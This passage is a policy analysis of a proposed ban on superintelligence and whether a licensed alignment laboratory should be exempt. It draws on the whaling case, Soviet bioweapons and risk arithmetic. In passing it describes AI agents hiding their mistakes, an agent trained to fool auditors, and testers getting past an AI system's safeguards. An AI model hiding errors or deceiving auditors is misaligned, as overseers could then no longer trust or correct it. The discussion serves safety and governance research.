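A dispute over whaling shows another way to judge a research exception under international law. A moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1985–86 season, but the whaling convention still lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used such permits in the Antarctic and sold the meat. The programme it launched in 2005 aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia challenged the programme at the International Court of Justice.

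The court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 on 31 March 2014. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and did not try to establish what Japanese officials privately wanted. The judges accepted that the programme could broadly count as scientific research, but found that Japan had barely considered methods that did not kill whales and had not properly justified its sample sizes. Japan kept the same aims even though it had caught only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons. The programme had no end date, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it, which used data from nine whales.

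This test is better than guessing at motives because it relies on plans and results that a judge can read. But the ruling came nine years after the programme began, when the whales were already dead. Japan returned to the Antarctic in 2015 with a new plan to take 333 minke whales a year, and in 2019 it left the whaling commission and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters. A laboratory could build a forbidden AI system in far less than nine years, so a regulator would have to apply the test before and during each experiment.

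### How alignment work can become capability work

Suppose a team wants to know whether agents hide their mistakes on long software projects. It builds hundreds of simulated projects, writes programs to score the results, trains an agent on the projects and keeps logs of its attempts. Building a stronger agent would require the same simulations, scoring programs and training code. The same engineers could do this work alongside the study, and could train the next agent on the logs of successful attempts.

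The only visible difference may be that the alignment team stops training once it has its answer, while the other team continues. Even this is not a reliable sign, because the alignment team may have a good reason to continue. If agents start hiding mistakes only when they become more skilled, researchers have to make them more skilled to observe this.

Some experiments produce tools that a host government might be tempted to use. For example, researchers can test auditors by training an agent to fool them, but an intelligence service could use the same agent. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, needed explosion chambers and milling machines, whereas a forbidden AI project could run on the laboratory's ordinary computers. Many of the people maintaining the code might not know the project existed.

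### Four safeguards

The table gives judgements of how each of four safeguards would have worked in the earlier cases. The entries for Biopreparat assume that inspectors could get in.

| Safeguard | Biopreparat | US projects | Japanese whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limits | Would have exposed the large factories but not the genetic research | Could have allowed the two Pentagon projects; only a limit of zero would have stopped the bomblet | Would have reduced the killing without showing whether it was research |
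| Mixed-nationality staff | Would have made weapons work riskier, though the army could have moved it to its own sites | Could have reassured other states, but would have shown them gaps in US defences | Little help, because the dispute was not about hidden activity |
| Published research plan | Would have described vaccine work, much of it real | Would have answered complaints about secrecy | Gave the court much of its evidence |
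| Design-fits-purpose test | Would have found equipment that vaccine work did not need | All three might have passed | Japan failed it |

Limits on the amount of computation would be most useful against a single large training run. Regulators should add up the computation used across all of a laboratory's projects, as they should for repeated training of one model. A limit would not reveal a team that used permitted agents to invent a better training method.

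Mixed-nationality staff would help only if the foreigners worked inside each sensitive team. Pasechnik ran a weapons laboratory without at first knowing what it was for, so a visiting scientist confined to one compartment could easily be fooled. The strict compartments that protect secrets from spies would weaken this safeguard.

A published plan would state the question, the number of runs, the model used for comparison and the result that would end the experiment. Dangerous details could go to inspectors alone. Inspectors can later compare the plan with what the laboratory did. Without that comparison, a plan proves little. Alibek wrote in 1998 that each suspicious Russian paper he had seen could be justified in some way as defence or vaccine research.

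**A design-fits-purpose test** would check whether the experiment is a sensible way to answer its question. A large experiment is suspicious only if its question doesn't call for one. In the earlier example, a training method cuts hidden mistakes from 30% of tasks to 3%. By a standard statistical calculation, about 30 tasks with each method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a laboratory that asked to run a million would need to explain why. But if the failure occurred once in 10,000 tasks, the team would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

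Inspectors could also look for a missing comparison model, or for a team that measured the agent's skill every week but rarely measured its honesty. Leitenberg reports a similar list for biology, in which an American military intelligence centre described 40 features in 1993 that help distinguish a weapons plant from a legitimate one, including its funding, air pressure and waste treatment.

Clear Vision shows where the design test fails. Building a bomblet is a sensible way to find out how a bomblet spreads germs, and building superintelligence might likewise be the best-designed experiment for learning how superintelligence behaves. A treaty would therefore need some flat prohibitions that no research purpose could override.

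### Treaty breakout from a licensed site

A host government could attempt treaty breakout in the open. The Soviet Union prepared for something similar with what Alibek calls "mobilization capacities", plants that did other work in peacetime but could switch quickly to weapons. By 1987 Biopreparat could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

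A licensed AI laboratory would have chips, experienced staff and models close to the forbidden kind. Suppose that training a forbidden system takes 10²⁶ FLOPs, an illustrative figure, and that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in the earlier calculations. If the laboratory already has a model that has completed three-quarters of this training, the same chips could finish in a quarter of the time. If its staff have also found a method that cuts the remaining computation to a third, the time falls to a twelfth of the original.

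| H100s at the site | Starting from nothing | Starting from the partly trained model | With the better method as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 9.5 months | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 29 days | 10 days |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 days | 1 day |

With 10,000 chips, the laboratory's own successes could shorten the warning from almost four months to ten days. Other governments would have to notice, agree on what was happening and act within those ten days.

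Scher and colleagues recognise a general version of this problem in their draft treaty, which leaves existing AI chips in use. They accept that a state defying the treaty might therefore move quickly. If everyone had scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, such a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough. It is harder to be as optimistic about a licensed laboratory, because its host would also have stronger models than anyone else could lawfully train.

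The best reply is that a known site is the easiest to watch and disable. Foreign scientists and inspectors would already be in the building, and expelling them would raise the alarm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can already deter rivals from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. It recommends placing AI infrastructure far from cities and making data centres more transparent to rivals. A licensed laboratory could follow both recommendations from the start, whereas rivals could not sabotage a secret one until they found it.

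This is a good reason to prefer a declared laboratory to a hidden one, but it does not make a declared laboratory safe. The isolation that keeps foreign hackers away from the weights would also keep them from sabotaging a forbidden training run. The remaining ways to stop the run would be to cut the power or bomb the building, and the host might have copied the weights to another site first.

Governments may also decide not to act. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, although other governments knew where its reactor was. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a nuclear bomb in secret. Attacking a laboratory in the United States or China would be far more dangerous than Israel's attack was, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

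Limiting what the host could do would be safer, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by restricting the size of reaction vessels. A laboratory with 1,000 chips could complete a licensed run of 10²⁵ FLOPs in 116 days, but would need more than three years to complete a forbidden run ten times larger from scratch. The host might have many more chips elsewhere, so the model weights need protection too. The laboratory could encrypt them so that nobody could load a model without keys from two governments. A host with physical access to the hardware might eventually break this protection, but the attempt would take time, which other governments could use to respond.

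## Whether the exemption weakens or sustains the ban

Even an honestly run, well-guarded licensed laboratory could undermine the ban it is exempt from, but it could also be the reason the ban survives. Nobody has tried such a ban, with or without an exemption, so the dispute rests on arguments about institutions and guesses about how fast alignment research would go.

### How an exemption could weaken the ban

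If legislators banned these systems as too dangerous and then licensed one site to build them, they would be conceding that good enough precautions make the work acceptable. A company with equally good precautions could then ask for a licence too. Supporters might cite smallpox, which only two laboratories hold, as a precedent, but hardly any business wants smallpox, so there is far less demand for licences than there would be for advanced AI.

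The laboratory would also have an incentive to grow. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the best researchers partly by offering resources that nobody else has. Researchers who come for those resources will probably want larger experiments, and governments would consult the same researchers on whether larger experiments are safe. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes a hypothetical case of regulation weakening gradually in China. Under pressure from AI companies and local officials, regulators overlook an under-reported training run, then a rigged test, until a company is heading for superintelligence and the regulator is either unaware or complicit. The scenario involves ordinary companies and proves nothing about a licensed laboratory. However, a licensed laboratory would start much closer to the forbidden system, so fewer small concessions would be enough to reach it.

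A third worry is that power will become concentrated. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint but fears that international versions of it will put AI development into too few hands. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. Rival states have no neutral body to do this, so the power to approve advanced AI tends to end up with whoever controls the AI. Miotti and Wasil say MAGIC would instead bring dangerous AI under democratic oversight, but this is hard to believe without voting rules.

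Scher and colleagues answer the charge that a ban helps authoritarians by arguing that continued development could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse than anything the inspectors they propose could do. This is a good defence of a ban, because nobody has the system under one, but a weaker defence of a laboratory that has it.

Other states may also want laboratories of their own. Carlsmith compares the rivalry between two countries to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other cooperates too. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it races to superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both hold back. Each has good reason to hold back while it believes the other is doing so, and a laboratory on the rival's soil makes that harder to believe. A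 shared site would help only the countries that share it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members.

### How an exemption could sustain the ban

Carlsmith doubts that a ban could last for decades, because governments change, many groups could build AI unsafely and research into algorithms is difficult to police. He calculates that if algorithms kept improving at their historical rate of about threefold a year, a rogue developer with a tenth of a leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a ban, but he is more confident that a ban could last a few years than forty.

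Scher and colleagues hope their treaty would last as long as necessary but admit that this may not be practical. World leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Research that brought a safe end to the ban closer would make them less likely to face that choice.

Governments may also be more willing to sign a ban that includes a serious plan for approving safe systems. Carlsmith thinks so, but he isn't certain, because "shut it all down" is a simpler demand and closer to what many campaigners believe.

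A laboratory may not shorten the ban. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too few and too slow, so he wants any pause to allow for AI systems that do alignment research. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this, because early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones are more dangerous to create. They add that no one can be confident that the early systems would be aligned, or that people could get honest work out of misaligned ones.

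Much of the case for an exemption depends on this disagreement. A few hundred scientists studying old models might shorten a forty-year ban only slightly. Thousands of AI systems doing research day and night might shorten it a lot, but a laboratory that used them would be more dangerous to license, because a system that can automate AI research is close to what the ban exists to prevent.

The other two benefits are smaller. The laboratory would employ only a fraction of the people who lost their jobs to the ban, though it could choose those best able to build a forbidden system in secret. Inspectors could also learn there what such a system looks like. They could record the power use and network traffic of several kinds of training, or read the logs of an agent that was hiding something, and then test their detectors on these known cases. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency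 would be nice* argues for open research across the whole field so that people "could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Open research would inform inspectors without a special laboratory, but it would make the same knowledge available to everyone else.

### Those who want no exemption, no end or no ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, see little use for a laboratory of this kind. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 blog post according to which both men think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would end the ban only after making people more intelligent, and would leave the problem to those people. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research into the internals of models. He expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it means changing living brains, and he points out that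 the more intelligent people may still have to experiment on AI. That would raise the question of a laboratory again.

Others want a permanent ban. The Sanders and Casar bill would impose one on superintelligence, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Aguirre for the view that some levels of AI should never exist. Aguirre's later essay limits prohibition mainly to superintelligence. A laboratory cannot shorten a permanent ban, so its only remaining use would be to help inspectors, who could learn most of what they need without anyone building a new system. Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no real ban could enforce that decision forever.

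The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects a long ban altogether. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, because medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

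(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, his model usually recommends waiting for some years at most. The exceptions are cases where the danger starts very high and falls slowly.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on his choice to consider only people alive today and leave future generations to later work. Carlsmith calls this a glaring omission for a decision about the whole human future. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the position of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's assumption that safety improves fastest just after systems capable of AGI exist and researchers can work on them does favour a laboratory. If it is true, a ban that stops development before such systems exist gives up the most productive years of research. But the assumption is an input to his model,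 so the model is not evidence for it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the July plan for a verified slowdown, takes a position between these camps. Axios reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and have companies be open about everything except their model weights. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, presents it as the least bad one he knows of. In a summary of the same interview, Rodriguez and Cox explain that development would pause in the mid-2030s, at AI that outperforms top human experts, and that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. The slowdown would then in effect be a ban, but ordinary companies would already own the systems that a licensed laboratory would have been set up to study.

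### A simple model of the trade

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that while a ban is in force there is a constant yearly risk *h* of an AI catastrophe, for instance because a secret project succeeds. Over *T* years the total risk is

1 − exp(−*hT*).

The figures below are invented for illustration. The laboratory adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk, to cover escapes, leaks and treaty breakout.

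| Case | Yearly risk | Length of ban | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 0.5% | 40 years | 18% |
| Laboratory halves the ban | 0.8% | 20 years | 15% |
| Laboratory does not shorten the ban | 0.8% | 40 years | 27% |

The two risks are equal when 0.8% × *T* equals 0.5% × 40, or when *T* is 25 years. On these numbers, the laboratory has to shorten the ban by more than 15 years to be worth its risk, which is a lot to expect of one institution.

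The most important thing missing from this model is the danger that remains when the ban ends and somebody builds the system. If that final risk is *r*, the total becomes

1 − exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*).

If the forty-year ban ends with a final risk of 5%, the total risk is 22%. A laboratory that halves the length of the ban, with the same final risk, lowers the total to 19%. But if the shorter ban ends with a final risk of 10%, because the researchers were too optimistic or the politicians too impatient, the total is 23%, which is higher than without the laboratory. The laboratory's advantage disappears once the final risk reaches about 9%. An error of four percentage points would be very easy to make, since nobody today can measure such a risk.

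A constant *h* is also unrealistic, because better algorithms would probably make a ban less effective over time. If the yearly risk without a laboratory rose steadily from zero to 1% over the forty years, the total would still be 18%, but most of the danger would come in the later years, which a shorter ban avoids. A laboratory that halved the length of the ban would then cut the total to about 10%, and the break-even length would rise to about 30 years. The laboratory might also lower the risk elsewhere by making inspectors more effective. If that reduction equaled the risk it added, the laboratory would break even without shortening the ban.

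The model also leaves out all non-AI catastrophes and deaths from disease. Bostrom gives these great weight, and they are reasons for a shorter ban. It also leaves out the concentration of power, which is a reason to have no laboratory, but nobody knows how to express that as a percentage.

### How a ban might end

Scher and colleagues give their treaty unlimited duration. Their conditions for lifting it include a record of success in alignment research, and world leaders could add progress on other problems, such as mass unemployment. A review conference would meet every three years, but any change to the text would need both American and Chinese consent. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer a treaty that can run for a long time and that leaders can end early.

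Finke looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them lists conditions that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose, so a ban on AI with a planned ending would be new. Most set rules for how a dissatisfied member can leave, and several members have left. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited warships after the First World War. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year.

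Finke uses four criteria to grade seven ways of relaxing a ban. Accuracy means the condition for relaxing the ban tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when somebody has met the condition. Sovereignty means states keep some freedom to change their minds, and precedent means earlier treaties have used something similar with success. He ranks accuracy first and precedent last.

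| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
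| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the row on a global project is instructive. The existence of such a project is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that AI has become safe. A global project could also become powerful relative to any single member, so Finke doubts that states would want to create one. If the ban could end only once a particular country had joined, that country could prolong the ban by staying out.

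"Preparedness" covers alignment research and society's readiness for its results. A licensed laboratory could contribute most to this condition, which is also the hardest to write down. Finke suggests that experts might list problems whose solution would justify more development, much as mathematicians publish lists of unsolved problems with prizes. One problem might be to build a capable system whose every output researchers can explain from what happens inside it. He doesn't claim that solving any single problem would be enough.

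He recommends a five-year ban, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The member states would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the ban by two years or end it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large data centre, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider who was catching up.

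A politician could believably promise five years, which is far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. But a government eager to resume development could create a deadlock by rejecting every proposed condition, then refuse the extension and wait for the ban to lapse. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock keeps the ban in place, and a state that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. That is safer, though it lets the United States and China each prolong the ban for reasons unrelated to safety. The four months also seem too generous for a government that hosts a licensed laboratory, since it would already have its data centre.

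However long the term, somebody will have to decide how much safety is enough. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof, because waiting is also dangerous. He puts the annual risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%, and an average person's annual risk of dying at about 0.75%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks research could achieve that reduction each year for some years, but perhaps not for decades. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires measurements that don't yet exist.

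### Whether the laboratory should help judge its own evidence

A licensed laboratory would know more about dangerous systems than anyone else, so governments would want its opinion. Its staff would have mixed motives, because ending the ban would end the laboratory's monopoly but would make them famous if their discovery were the reason. Finke also expects some companies to try to satisfy a condition for ending the ban regardless of its purpose, and other groups to try to keep the ban after the danger has passed. Outsiders could not simply correct for any bias in the laboratory's advice, because they would not know its direction.

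A second weakness of closed testing is that a laboratory's own staff, however honest, may not think of what a stranger would try. Finke describes a trial in which invited testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one AI system's safeguards. They got through in many cases, but nobody defeated all ten tests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated all ten within five days.

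Even good safety tests can leave a lot of doubt. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time. A system with half the risk would do so 59% of the time, so five passes would do little to distinguish the two. Bostrom notes that such tests are better at catching a terrible system than at separating a fairly dangerous one from a safer one. He adds that they are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

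The obvious remedy is to separate the people who produce the evidence from those who judge it. Carlsmith explains that this is hard between rivals, because an international panel would need an American company's secrets to judge its system, and the US government would assume that Chinese panel members were passing them on. A shared laboratory would ease this problem, because if American and Chinese scientists had done the research together, a panel from both countries would learn little that their governments did not already know. The panel should write its standards before it sees any results, and the laboratory's staff should answer its questions but have no vote. An outside team should then repeat the decisive experiments inside the laboratory.

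### Three packages compared

The arguments lead to different conclusions for different exemptions. The table compares three exemptions, using the earlier illustrative model with a yearly risk of 0.5% without a laboratory. The added risks are again assumptions.

| | No exemption | Study of existing models only | New systems at one world site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Theory and small models | Running, testing and examining models that predate the ban | Training beyond the ceiling |
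| Closest proposal | Yudkowsky and Soares | The MIRI draft's tests by officials | MAGIC |
| Assumed added yearly risk | None | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Ban length that gives a total risk of 18% | 40 years | 33 years | 20 years |
| Main weakness | Little evidence for ending the ban | Old models may not show the hardest problems | Concentrated power and a short road to treaty breakout |

A ban with no exemption is the clearest law, because any large training run is a crime, whoever carries it out. It suits people who want the ban to be permanent, or who expect nothing useful from experiments on today's kind of AI. For everyone else it postpones the problem, because after twenty years governments would have better theory but hardly more experience of dangerous systems than when the ban began.

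Restricting the laboratory to existing models gives up some knowledge for a large gain in safety. The site would hold no half-trained successor that a host government could finish training. Inspectors would only have to distinguish training a model from running one, as Kimpson's power sensor did on a single chip. The models of late 2026 are also far more worth studying than those available in 2025, when the MIRI draft was written. They are more dangerous to run for the same reason, so the laboratory needs strict limits on what agents may work on, especially AI research.

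It also needs a definition, since examining a model can involve some training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how to check compliance with research bans, deliberately leaves open what to ban. A workable rule might let staff train small tools for reading a model but not change the model itself. That would exclude some valuable experiments, such as the hidden-goal test for auditors.

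Building new systems at a world site could let researchers answer questions that they cannot answer by studying old models. But in the illustrative model, the site would have to shorten a forty-year ban by half just to break even, and all four arguments against an exemption apply to it fully. Such a site makes sense only if research on existing models has stalled for lack of stronger ones, and if the laboratory has already kept the existing models secure for years. Nobody can know on the day a ban begins whether either condition will be met, so a treaty should start by allowing work on existing models at most, and require a separate decision before anyone builds a new one.

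The laboratory's licence should also have an expiry date, but the ban should not. Carlsmith mentions sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a fixed date unless governments renew them, as one protection against abuse. If the licence expired every three years, a deadlock between governments would close the laboratory and leave the ban in force.
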